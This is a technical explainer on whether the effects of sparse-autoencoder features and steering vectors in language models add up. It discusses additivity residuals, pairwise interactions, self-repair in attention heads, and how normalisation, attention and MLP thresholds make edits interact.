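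This is the ANOVA of a complete factorial design with 16 two-level factors. The residual is the interactions' share of the total sum of squares. For a pair of features, $c_B$ is a quarter of the 2×2 interaction contrast, averaged over every combination of the other 14 features. If the contrast is 1 for half of these combinations and −1 for the other half, the pair's term is zero, but the contrast still adds to the residual as an interaction among three or more features.

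### A small residual can hide a large interaction

Suppose the France and capital cities features from the flight example are both active on a prompt, and keeping or removing each one gives the same four logit differences as before.

| Features kept | Response | Best additive fit | Error of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| France | 1 | 1.25 | +0.25 |
| Capitals | 2 | 2.25 | +0.25 |
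| Both | 4 | 3.75 | −0.25 |

The responses have a mean of 1.75 and a variance of 2.1875. The fit is off by 0.25 in every row, so its mean squared error is 0.0625. The additivity residual is therefore 0.0625/2.1875, or 2.9%, even though the joint effect is a third larger than the sum of the separate effects.

The two numbers differ because the regression gives each feature its main effect, which is 1.5 for France, rather than its separate effect. This spreads the interaction over all four rows, so each row has a smaller error. Squaring the errors then makes them look even smaller.

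The contrast can be even larger with more features. Suppose each of 16 features adds 1 to the output by itself, and each pair adds another 0.05 when both are present. All 16 together have an effect of 16 + 120 × 0.05 = 22, which is 37.5% more than the sum of their separate effects, but the additivity residual is only 0.25%. This is because about 98% of random subsets contain between 4 and 12 of the features, and the response is very close to a straight line over that range.

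The best additive model of this response gives each feature an effect of 1.375, and these effects sum to exactly 22. Removing one feature at a time from the complete set would instead give an effect of 1.75 for each and a predicted total of 28. Adding one at a time to the empty set would give a predicted total of 16. The residual of 0.25% measures how well the regression predicts typical subsets, so it doesn't justify summing effects from one-at-a-time experiments. The error from summing them probably explains part of the gap between 0.65 and 0.34 in the image classifier.

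Redundancy instead makes the sum of the individual effects smaller than the combined effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes tests on GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Eleven attention heads help supply that name, and some act as backups for others. Removing each head alone lowered the model's preference for the correct name by amounts that summed to 0.67 logits, but removing all eleven together lowered it by 1.30 logits. The effects of a random set of eleven heads were approximately additive.

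### Shapley values weight the subsets differently

Game theorists have a similar problem when they divide a group's winnings among its members. A player's Shapley value is the average amount the player adds to the group, taken over every order in which the players could join. In the example with France and capitals, France adds 1 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1.5, the same as its main effect.

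Interaction indices extend this idea by scoring groups as well as individual players. *Faith-Shap* (2022) chooses the scores that make the best low-order prediction of the response, as a pairwise regression does, but weights the subsets unequally. *TT-FSI* (2026) presents a closed formula for these scores, which avoids solving the regression over all the subsets directly.

For 16 features, the regression that reproduces Shapley values puts 32% of its weight on subsets that contain exactly one feature or all but one. When each feature is included with probability 1/2, only 0.05% of subsets fall into this group. Shapley-type scores therefore depend much more on what a feature does alone, or on what removing it does to an otherwise intact model.

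Ma and colleagues chose equal weights because the variance divides neatly only when the weights are equal, or at least when each feature is kept or removed independently of the others. They also point out that the scores for individual features and pairs don't determine the residual. In their regression, changing only the interactions among three or more features leaves all of those scores the same but changes how much they leave unexplained.

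### Small residuals in six behaviours

The main experiments use Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, with 1,000 prompts for each of six behaviours. The behaviours are copying a repeated name, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, choosing a gendered pronoun, recalling facts from the CounterFact dataset, identifying the recipient in sentences like the one about Mary and John, and deciding which of two things is greater. The readout is a logit difference except for CounterFact, where it is the raw logit of the correct answer. This table shows the median additivity residual over prompts, in per cent.

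| Behaviour | Gemma, layer 22 | Mistral, layer 24 | Llama, layer 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 3.7 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 3.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Gendered pronouns | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.2 |
| CounterFact | 5.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| Recipient of an action | 4.2 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| Greater than | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

The median residual was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour. A squared error can't be negative, so this result needs a comparison. When Ma and colleagues replaced the rest of the model with a linear function of the edited activation, the largest median residual was about 0.00000000000016, so the positive values in the real models are not an artefact of the fitting procedure. The procedure also recovered residuals of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 from artificial responses built to have those values.

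The additive model worked very well for most purposes. Rank fidelity, the rank correlation between predicted and actual responses to unseen subsets, averaged 0.978 over the 18 settings in the table. The pairwise model averaged 0.996 and did better in every setting. When the additive model was used to pick the unseen subset with the highest response, its choice fell short of the true best by 2.7% of the range on average, compared with 0.5% for the pairwise model.

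Small residuals and good rankings go together for a mathematical reason. If a model puts two subsets in the wrong order, its errors on them must differ by at least as much as the true responses do, so misordering two subsets with very different responses requires a large error on at least one of them. Ma and colleagues define an ordering error, which weights each misordered pair by the squared difference between its true responses, and prove that for the best additive model this error can't exceed the additivity residual. In the 18 settings, the ordering error was between 0.03% and 0.36%, far below that limit.

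The additive model was worse at predicting whether a subset would give a higher or lower response than the unedited model. It got the direction wrong for 4.5% to 12.9% of unseen subsets, depending on the setting, while the pairwise model got 2.3% to 10.7% wrong. Some of these mistakes are avoidable, because the comparison uses each model's prediction for the complete set of 16 features, an extreme case that random subsets almost never include. The experimenter could have measured that response instead.

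Results also vary a lot between prompts, which the medians don't show. In Mistral, the tenth of prompts with the lowest residuals had an average rank fidelity of 0.994, and the tenth with the highest had 0.941. One pronoun prompt in Llama had a residual of 17%, and pairs accounted for about three-quarters of it. When explaining a particular answer, it makes sense to measure the residual on that prompt.

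SAE quality scores cannot replace this measurement. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs trained on the same layer of Gemma-3 1B. Across prompts, the additivity residual had rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.43 with how often the additive model got the direction wrong, while the SAE's reconstruction error had correlations between −0.11 and −0.01. The residual is only a moderate predictor of these errors, but the results suggest that reconstruction error barely predicts them.

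### Fitting error makes pairs look less useful

The reported residuals include both error from interactions that the best additive or pairwise model can't represent and error from estimating the coefficients from 256 subsets instead of all 65,536.

A standard approximation for least squares gives a sense of the second error. If the left-out interactions behave like random noise, estimating $k$ coefficients from $M$ subsets multiplies the error on new subsets by about

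$$1 + \frac{k}{M - k - 1}$$

For the additive model this is 1.07, so the residuals in the table are probably only slightly too high. For the pairwise model it is 2.16, so an estimated $\mathrm{SAR}_2$ may be about twice its true value. Consistent with this, the pairwise residual changed by about 21% when the number of fitting subsets rose from 224 to 256. Ma and colleagues advise against treating the pairwise residual as precise.

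The bias is against the pairwise model, so it can't explain the finding that pairs help. In most of the 18 settings, pairs recovered between 60 and 87% of what the additive model missed, and the share would probably be higher with more subsets.

The pairwise model might have done better simply because it had 120 extra coefficients. To check this, Ma and colleagues kept the 17 additive coefficients but replaced the pairwise terms with terms for 120 randomly chosen triples of features. They fitted 50 of these control models for every prompt. The pairwise model had better rank fidelity and lower ordering error than the typical control in all 18 settings. For pronouns in Mistral, for example, the median rank fidelity was 0.991 for the pairwise model and 0.953 for the controls.

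Their figures also show that, in every setting, the typical control with random triples had a higher ordering error than the additive model alone. The extra coefficients mostly added fitting error. These results are good evidence that pairs matter, but not that triples are unimportant, because each control contained only 120 of the 560 possible triples and would have missed most three-way interactions.

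A model with all the pairs and triples has 697 coefficients, so fitting it by ordinary regression takes well over 697 subsets per prompt. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) looked for larger interactions using fewer model runs. They hid random sets of words or image patches from a model and recorded the output. When a group of inputs had an important interaction, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one member were also important. Decision trees are good at finding this nested structure, so they fitted a collection of trees to the outputs and read the interactions off the trees. *SPEX* (2025), an earlier method that uses structured patterns of hidden inputs, takes about 20,000 runs to find interactions among up to five of 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* was equally accurate with about a tenth as many runs. The same approach could work for SAE features if their interactions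 are nested too.

### Are SAE features special?

Small residuals might not be due to the SAE. If the rest of the model were nearly linear over these activations, any way of dividing the same change into 16 parts would give nearly additive effects. Ma and colleagues test this by using a random rotation to mix the 16 contributions into 16 new ones with the same total and span.

A case with three features shows what this does. If $\delta_1$, $\delta_2$ and $\delta_3$ are the original contributions, one possible set of new ones is

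$$\delta_1' = -\tfrac13\delta_1 + \tfrac23\delta_2 + \tfrac23\delta_3$$
$$\delta_2' = \tfrac23\delta_1 - \tfrac13\delta_2 + \tfrac23\delta_3$$
$$\delta_3' = \tfrac23\delta_1 + \tfrac23\delta_2 - \tfrac13\delta_3$$

The sum is still $\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \delta_3$, so keeping all three parts restores the original activation. But each part is now a blend that doesn't correspond to any one SAE feature.

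In all 18 settings, each tested with 100 prompts and eight rotations per prompt, the SAE features had a lower median residual than the rotated parts. For verb agreement in Mistral, the median was 0.022 for the SAE features and 0.120 for the rotated parts. For greater-than comparisons in the same model, the medians were 0.065 and 0.066, and the SAE features had a lower residual than the typical rotation on only 54% of prompts. So the choice of coordinates matters, but how much varies widely by task.

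A plausible explanation makes the result less impressive. Removing an SAE feature sets its strength to zero, which is an ordinary value, while removing rotated parts leaves features at a fraction of their natural strength, above it, or below zero. In the three-feature example, keeping only $\delta_1'$ puts the first feature at minus a third of its natural strength, and an encoder never returns a negative strength.

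Over random subsets of either the original features or the rotated parts, each feature's strength averages half its natural value, with a standard deviation of also half that value. When the subsets are of original features, each strength is either zero or its natural value. With 16 rotated parts, the strengths roughly follow a bell curve, so about one in six is negative, or two or three features in a typical subset. These activations may be unlike any that occur in real text, and later layers may respond to them less linearly for that reason alone. Ma and colleagues don't test how natural the rotated activations are.

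In a separate check, they removed only half of each missing contribution. Doing the same with the rotated parts would raise the average strength to three-quarters of its natural value and halve the spread, leaving only about one strength in a thousand below zero. If the SAE features still had clearly lower residuals, negative strengths could not be the main reason for the difference.

Geometry might also contribute. Normalisation depends on the length of the whole vector. If contributions are perpendicular, each adds a fixed amount to the squared length, regardless of which others are present. Rotating perpendicular contributions of unequal length makes them overlap, so the amount each adds then depends on the others. Any set of nearly perpendicular directions could therefore have part of the advantage, whether or not they represent concepts the model uses.

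### Earlier layers are less additive

All the residuals in the table of six behaviours come from fairly late layers. For three of the behaviours, Ma and colleagues also compared an early layer (8 or 9) with the latest one they sampled (29 in Gemma, 24 in Mistral and 27 in Llama). These are the median residuals in per cent.

| Model | Copying a name | CounterFact | Recipient of an action |
|---|---|---|---|
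| Gemma | 11.2 → 1.2 | 17.2 → 7.6 | 22.6 → 7.3 |
| Mistral | 17.7 → 2.0 | 26.6 → 5.5 | 12.7 → 1.5 |
| Llama | 20.0 → 25.6 | 28.2 → 9.2 | 21.5 → 17.7 |

The residual was lower at the later layer in eight of the nine comparisons, and pairs recovered a larger share of it in all nine, so interactions late in the model are both smaller and simpler. This is probably largely because an edit near the end passes through fewer non-linear layers. Rotated parts also had lower residuals at the later layer in eight of nine cases, which can't be due to the SAE.

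The residual doesn't fall steadily with depth. For greater-than comparisons in Llama, it was 32% at layer 8, 13% at layer 16, 6% at layer 21 and 21% at layer 27. Gemma's residual for the same task was also lowest at layer 22 and was three times as high at layer 29. The main results use layer 21 of Llama and layer 22 of Gemma, so "a few per cent" would be a poor guess for an SAE at another depth. For features from the first half of a model, an additive description will probably miss roughly 10 to 30% of the variation.

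Butler and colleagues found an apparently opposite trend in the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where interactions between heads in the same layer became more important in deeper layers. Both results can be true, because removing a head removes its effects on every feature it contributes to, and heads in a deep layer may have overlapping functions. A trend in one kind of component therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

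### Which features, and how large a change

The 16 features are those with the highest strengths, which may not be those with the largest effects. All other active features stay fixed, as do the activations at other tokens, so the test leaves out any interactions with those features or between positions. In Gemma-3 1B, increasing the number of features from six to 20 raised the residual from 4.6% to 8.7% for greater-than comparisons and from 2.1% to 3.2% for copying. These results give no upper bound on the residual for all active features, so a residual for 16 features describes only an explanation of that size.

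The experiment sets each feature to either its natural strength or zero, so it never pushes a feature above the level the prompt already gives it. With only two levels, it also can't detect curvature in a single feature's effect. Steering often uses strengths several times the observed maximum, where non-linear effects should be larger. Consistent with this, removing only half of each missing contribution lowered the additivity residual in eight of nine settings. Going from removing features to clamping several of them at ten times their maximum is a much bigger change than going from half to full removal, and these experiments didn't measure how additive the effects would be at those strengths.

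### Steering with sixteen features at once

Ma and colleagues also tested adding directions instead of removing them. They used 16 features from *CorrSteer* (2025). This method selects features whose activity correlates with correct answers, sets each feature's steering strength to its average activity on questions the model got right, and then checks whether steering improves performance. Each of the features is on a different layer of Llama-3.1 8B, from layer 12 to layer 30.

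They steered the model with 1,024 random combinations of these features and measured its accuracy on 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions, 100 from each of 14 subjects. They fitted the additive and pairwise models to half of the combinations and tested them on the other half. The additive model left 64% of the variation unexplained, and the pairwise model left 39%. By the earlier approximation for fitting error, unlimited data would bring the pairwise figure closer to 30% but hardly change the additive one.

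The 64% is far higher than the few per cent in the removal experiments, but this may not mean that steering effects add less well than removal effects, because the two tests differ in several ways. The most important difference may be the readout. Accuracy counts the questions on which the correct answer has the highest score, so each question's contribution changes in a sudden jump. Suppose the right answer trails its rival by 1 logit, and each of two features narrows the gap by 0.6. Neither feature changes the answer by itself, but together they do, so accuracy shows a strong interaction even though the effects on the logits add perfectly. Measuring logit differences for the same 1,024 combinations would show how much of the 64% comes from this threshold.

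The spread over layers also matters, because steering at layer 12 changes the activations that reach every later layer. Edits at those layers then act on activations that have already changed. In the removal experiments, all the edits happen at the same place.

The overall figure is also less certain than its two decimal places suggest. In a smaller run with 384 combinations, the additive model left 78% of the variation unexplained for 16 features and 26% for six. Results vary even more between individual subjects, with the additive model leaving 22% unexplained for engineering and 92% for chemistry. In five of the 14 subjects, the pairwise model predicted unseen combinations worse than the additive model, most clearly in law, where it left 93% unexplained and the additive model left 77%. With only 100 questions per subject, a single answer changes accuracy by one percentage point, and 120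 pair coefficients can easily fit such jumps.

Whatever causes the interaction, a developer who cares about accuracy would often choose the wrong combination by adding up separate scores. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports a similar practical problem with steering towards several style preferences at once. Under every method of combining the vectors, the traits were expressed less as the number of vectors grew, and with four traits most methods produced no expression or a negative score. Methods that scaled the vectors to length 1 kept the text much more coherent, which suggests that the size of the combined change causes some of the damage. These scores are ratings of finished text, so, like accuracy, they can't show whether the effects on the logits stopped adding up.

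## Why effects interact inside the model

When the effects of two edits at the same layer and token don't add in the logits, a later part of the model has combined them non-linearly. Normalisation, attention and the MLPs can all do this, and each tends to produce a different pattern in the four cells of a 2×2 test.

### Normalisation

In a simple example, an activation has two entries, both equal to 1. The normalisation step divides the vector by its length, and the readout is the first entry of the result. Edit A adds 2 to the activation's first entry, and edit B adds 2 to its second.

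| Edits | Vector | Length | Readout | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 0.71 | |
| A only | (3, 1) | 3.16 | 0.95 | +0.24 |
| B only | (1, 3) | 3.16 | 0.32 | −0.39 |
| Both | (3, 3) | 4.24 | 0.71 | 0 |

The separate effects sum to −0.15 and the joint effect is 0, so the interaction contrast is 0.15. Edit B does not change the first entry and lowers the readout only by making the vector longer.

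Multiplying each readout by its vector's length gives 1, 3, 1 and 3, and the contrast of those numbers is zero. The same method works on a real model's final normalisation. An experimenter records the number that the normalisation divides by in each of the four runs, subtracts from each logit difference any constant that the model adds after this step, multiplies the result by that run's divisor, and checks whether the interaction disappears. Another sign that the interaction comes from the final normalisation is that all logit differences are rescaled by the same factor, including those between words that neither edit favours.

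Arithmetic on the final logits can't undo the normalisation steps inside the layers. The alternative is to freeze those steps by dividing by the numbers from the unedited run in all four cells. In the example, dividing every vector by 1.41 gives readouts of 0.71, 2.12, 0.71 and 2.12. This removes the interaction but raises A's separate effect from 0.24 to 1.41. Because freezing a part can greatly change the separate effects, a report should give them as well as the contrast.

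### Attention

An attention head computes a weight and a vector of content to copy for each token it can attend to. Its output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its weight. If one edit changes a token's weight and another changes its vector, their effects multiply.

Suppose an attention head puts a weight of 0.2 on the word "France", and the content there adds 1 logit per unit of weight, so the head contributes 0.2 logits. Edit A raises the weight to 0.6, and edit B raises the content to 3 logits per unit. Either edit alone raises the contribution to 0.6, an effect of 0.4. Together they raise it to 1.8, an effect of 1.6. The contrast is the joint effect minus the two separate effects, or 0.8, which equals the change in weight (0.4) times the change in content (2). It would be negative if A lowered the weight instead.

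Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so edits to the last token of the prompt can't change the content at earlier tokens. Two such edits can therefore interact through the product of attention weight and content only where the last token attends to itself. They can still interact through the weights, because a head computes its weights with a softmax. Contributions that add exactly in the scores before the softmax do not add in the weights, just as additive changes in log-odds do not add in probabilities.

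Clamping a feature at every token allows the full product. If editing every token produces a much larger interaction than editing only the last one, attention is a likely cause, although the total dose is also larger.

### MLPs and thresholds

A simple MLP neuron outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, then outputs the amount by which the input exceeds it. If the input starts 1.5 below the threshold and each edit adds 1, neither edit alone has any effect, but together they produce an output of 0.5. If the input starts 0.5 above the threshold, the output is 0.5 with no edit, 1.5 with either edit and 2.5 with both, so the effects add exactly. An interaction from a threshold tends to be zero on some prompts and large on others, and it can vanish abruptly when the experimenter makes the edits smaller. An average over thousands of neurons will look smoother.

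However, a single threshold can't produce every pattern. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a "parallelogram constraint" on units that apply a threshold to a sum of inputs. If such a unit is active with A alone and with B alone, it must also be active in at least one of the other two conditions, neither or both, because the inputs for A alone and B alone add up to the same total as the inputs for neither and both.

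A unit that recognises a sum of 5 from both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would also have to respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so the model needs an intermediate step. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it has features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. For the same reason, if a later feature in a clamping experiment is active only when exactly one of the two edits is made, it must lie at least two non-linear steps after the edits.

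### Bilinear MLPs

In an ordinary MLP, it is hard to predict from the weights which features will interact, because the interactions depend on which neurons are past their thresholds. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied bilinear layers, which avoid this problem. For each neuron, a bilinear layer computes two weighted sums of its input and multiplies them. It has no other non-linearity, yet it performs almost as well in language modelling as the gated layers common in current models.

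The layer's output along any chosen direction is a sum of products of pairs of input entries. With $x$ for the input and $Q$ for a symmetric matrix computed from the weights, it is

$$f(x) = x^\top Q\, x$$

Adding $s\,d_1$ and $t\,d_2$ to the input gives an interaction contrast of exactly

$$I = 2\,s\,t\; d_1^\top Q\, d_2$$

The interaction term does not contain the input $x$, so within this layer the two features interact by the same amount on every prompt. The separate effect of the first feature is $2s\,d_1^\top Q x + s^2 d_1^\top Q d_1$, which depends on the prompt and is usually non-linear in the dose $s$.

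Pearce and colleagues applied this to a six-layer model trained on simple stories, with SAEs on the inputs and outputs of its MLPs. They examined one output feature that is active on words like "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely. In the layer's weights, input features for negation have strong positive interactions with input features that promote negative words. Either kind alone has almost no effect on the output feature, so the layer computes something close to "negation and negative sentiment".

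Most of this comes from two directions in $Q$, with weights of 0.62 and −0.66. The layer squares the input's component along each direction, multiplies it by the weight and adds the results. If sentiment contributes $p$ to both components, while negation contributes $n$ to one and $-n$ to the other, the result is roughly proportional to

$$(p+n)^2 - (p-n)^2 = 4pn$$

The squares cancel, leaving only the product. This two-direction approximation had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual strength, and 0.76 when the feature was active.

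Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit. It also shows how features combine to activate another feature, not how they affect the logits, and later layers can change the interaction again. But in three bilinear models, including two larger ones trained on web text, two directions were enough to approximate most output features with a correlation above 0.75 when those features were active. Many interactions in such layers may therefore be simple enough to read from the weights. The models that researchers usually test with SAEs don't have bilinear layers, so they still require the 2×2 test.

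### Self-repair

Interactions also arise when backup components take over the work of an ablated one, which researchers call self-repair.

The clearest measurements come from *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the July 2026 study of sentences like the one about Mary and John, in which removing eleven of GPT-2 Small's attention heads together cost almost twice the sum of their separate effects. The eleven consist of three main heads, which normally supply the correct name, and eight backups. Treating each group as one factor turns the results into a 2×2 test on the logit difference between the correct name and its rival:

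| | Backups present | Backups removed |
|---|---|---|
| Main heads present | 2.57 | 2.27 |
| Main heads removed | 2.29 | 1.27 |

Removing the main heads causes a loss of 0.28, removing the backups 0.30, and removing both 1.30. The joint loss is 0.72 larger than the sum of the two separate losses (a contrast of −0.72), so more than half of it is interaction. Effects within each group are much closer to additive. The losses from removing heads individually sum to 0.30 for the main heads and 0.37 for the backups, compared with 0.28 and 0.30 for removing each group together.

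Removing the main heads takes away a direct contribution of 2.52 to the logit difference, and the remaining heads partly make up for it. The contribution of the known backups rises from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads rises from −0.77 to 0.39, so the backups supply only about half of the recovery. Some of the rest probably comes from heads that normally suppress the correct name and do so less once the main heads no longer promote it.

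Normalisation could in principle cause all this, since removing the main heads changes the length of the vector that later parts of the model receive. But when the researchers froze the normalisation denominators, the backups' effects still grew about 81% as much, so rescaling is at most a minor cause. They also removed the main heads in four equal steps, and the average effect of removing one backup rose almost evenly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. This pattern fits a product of the two doses better than a single sharp threshold, although averaging over eight heads and many prompts could hide several thresholds.

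Experimenters can use the study's search method on SAE features. The method measures each head's effect with the main heads present and with them removed, then ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. This is a 2×2 test in which one factor, the removal of the main heads, is the same for every candidate. Among 141 candidate heads, this ranking placed about six of the eight backup heads in its top 20, while a ranking by ordinary single ablations placed none there.

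For an SAE with 7,500 features, the same search would need about 15,000 runs per prompt, instead of the 28 million needed to test every pair. But it finds interactions only with the features the experimenter chose to remove at the start. The published results are also for attention heads, and the amount of self-repair may be quite different for SAE features, because removing a feature takes away one direction while removing a head takes away everything it writes.

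### Overlapping directions

Overlap between two steering directions does not by itself make their effects interact, though it is a common explanation for why steering vectors often work less well together than alone. Suppose two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.3, and an experimenter adds 10 units of each. The activation moves 13 units along the first direction, 10 from the first vector and 3 from the second. Each vector would have moved it by the same amount alone, so the combined change is exactly the sum of the separate changes. In an affine model, the interaction contrast would be zero however much the directions overlapped. Overlap appears in the single-edit cells, because each vector also has some of the other's effect.

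Overlap between edits does matter when the response is non-linear. If both edits point in the same direction and the response follows the curve used earlier for the France feature, $y = 2\tanh(\Delta/25)$, twenty units from either edit alone raise the logit difference by 1.33, while forty units from both raise it by 1.84, so the contrast is −0.81. The contrast is negative only because that direction's effect levels off, and an experimenter could have predicted it from a dose-response curve for that direction. In the normalisation example, by contrast, the two edits interacted even though they were perpendicular.

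Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) nevertheless suggest in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* that vectors may need to be nearly perpendicular to be combined. They steered four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters towards another language, shorter answers and compliance with harmful requests. The cosines between the three types of vector were close to zero at all depths, though slightly positive for language and conciseness at late layers. Steering for that pair was also less reliable. It generally did worse than asking for both in the prompt, while steering for language and compliance did better than asking.

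There are several reasons to doubt that overlap caused the difference. In every model, Kang and colleagues added both vectors before the middle of the network, whereas the overlap appeared late. Getting a model to be brief by prompting is much easier than getting it to comply with a harmful request, so the two prompt baselines aren't comparable. They also measured conciseness in tokens relative to an unsteered answer, which penalises languages that need more tokens for the same content. The overlap was largest for those languages, so token counts could explain both results.

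In support of their view, Kang and colleagues found that combining the language and compliance vectors in Qwen2.5-32B hurt performance only for German and Russian, the languages where the two vectors had the highest late-layer cosine similarity. They call this evidence preliminary. Like other scores of generated text, theirs can't show whether the two vectors' effects on the logits were additive.

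In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a small non-linear classifier to recognise several tones or debating styles in a model's activations. They then moved each activation in the direction that most increased the classifier's scores for the desired styles, rather than adding a fixed vector. This direction depends on the current activation and on the whole combination of styles. On three models, a second classifier at the last layer detected the target styles more strongly with this method than with an average of separate steering vectors.

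This supports the practical case for choosing a joint direction, but the cause could be dilution rather than interaction, since an average of three vectors contains only a third of each. The evidence of improvement is also weaker than it appears. The second classifier had the same architecture as the one used for steering, and a language model judge agreed with it in 10 of 15 comparisons. At least that much agreement would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

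### How attribution graphs get linear edges

Attribution graphs need a single number for each arrow between features, so Ameisen and colleagues remove most sources of interaction before they draw the graph:

1. They replace the MLPs with a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from a small number of active features.
2. They add the transcoder's remaining error back as a constant, so the output on this prompt matches the original model's exactly.
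3. They hold the attention weights and the normalisation denominators at their values from an ordinary run.

The only non-linearity left is the threshold at each feature. The number on each arrow is the source feature's strength times a fixed weight, and the numbers on the arrows into a feature sum exactly to its input before the threshold. They add up by construction, so this isn't evidence that effects add in the original model.

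Even inside the graph, the share of a feature's input that an arrow supplies can differ from the share of the feature's activation lost when that input is removed. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1 and two inputs of 0.8. It is active with a strength of 1.6, and each arrow supplies half of its input. Removing either input leaves 0.8, which is below the threshold, so the feature switches off completely.

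A graph that holds attention fixed doesn't show why a head attends where it does. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". The graph shows that the model outputs "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that the head attended to "Sally" because the word before it was "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question, the graph shows the model copying the letter B but not how it determined that B was correct. Ameisen and colleagues say this makes the graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts. Attention scores come from products of two tokens' vectors, so a complete account would have to attribute them to pairs of features, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

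Ameisen and colleagues check the graphs by changing features in the original model. The graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first. They also compared how the simplified and original models respond to the same change. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the errors compounded over further layers, and the sizes of the responses were less accurate than their directions. They suspect that the frozen denominators are the cause. This is plausible because freezing one denominator in the two-entry example raised an effect from 0.24 to 1.41.

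The interventions in these checks hold attention weights fixed, as the graphs do, so the checks can't detect an interaction that passes through attention. Most of the interventions also change one feature or one group of related features at a time.

In one of their case studies, an 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Suppressing the features for "Digital" or those for "Analytics" weakens later features that promote words starting with "DA". A 2×2 test would also suppress both sets together, with attention free to change, to show whether the two effects add.

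### Finding the source of an interaction

The same freezing technique can trace an interaction to its source. An experimenter runs the ordinary 2×2 test, then repeats all four cells while holding one kind of part at its values from the unedited run. The results might look like this:

| Attention weights | Denominators free | Denominators frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Frozen | 0.25 | 0.20 |

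Each entry is an interaction contrast. Freezing the attention weights lowers the contrast by 0.35 if normalisation runs as usual and by 0.30 if it is frozen, so changes in attention account for roughly half of the interaction. Normalisation accounts for 0.10 if attention runs as usual and 0.05 if it is frozen. These sources can themselves interact, so it helps to run all four combinations instead of freezing one part at a time. With both frozen, only the MLPs are non-linear, so they must produce the remaining 0.20. Holding the MLPs' outputs fixed as well should bring the contrast to zero apart from rounding, and any other result means there is a bug.

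Freezing a part's output removes its ordinary effects along with its interactions. A more selective method changes only the joint run, setting the part's output to the additive prediction, which is its output with A alone plus its output with B alone, minus its output with neither. In the attention example, the head would contribute 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0 instead of 1.8. The separate effects would stay at 0.4 each, and the contrast would fall from 0.8 to 0. Testing parts in order from the edited layer upwards shows where the interaction first appears, since later parts may only be passing it on.

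Changing the doses is a check that doesn't require freezing anything. If the interaction is a product, as in a bilinear layer, dividing the contrast by the product of the two doses gives the same number each time. If the interaction comes from a threshold, the contrast is zero up to some dose and then rises suddenly. If the directions overlap, the experimenter can remove the second direction's component along the first and repeat the test to see how much of the interaction came from pushing twice in the same direction.

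Freezing tests need controls, as feature edits do. *Conditional Co-Ablation* removed the main heads and then held the eight known backups at their original outputs, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Holding eight other heads fixed instead, none of them known backups, lowered it by 1.36. A large drop shows that a part's response to the edit matters for the output, but not that the part is the backup. To show that, the experimenter also has to show that the part's own effect grows when the main heads are removed.
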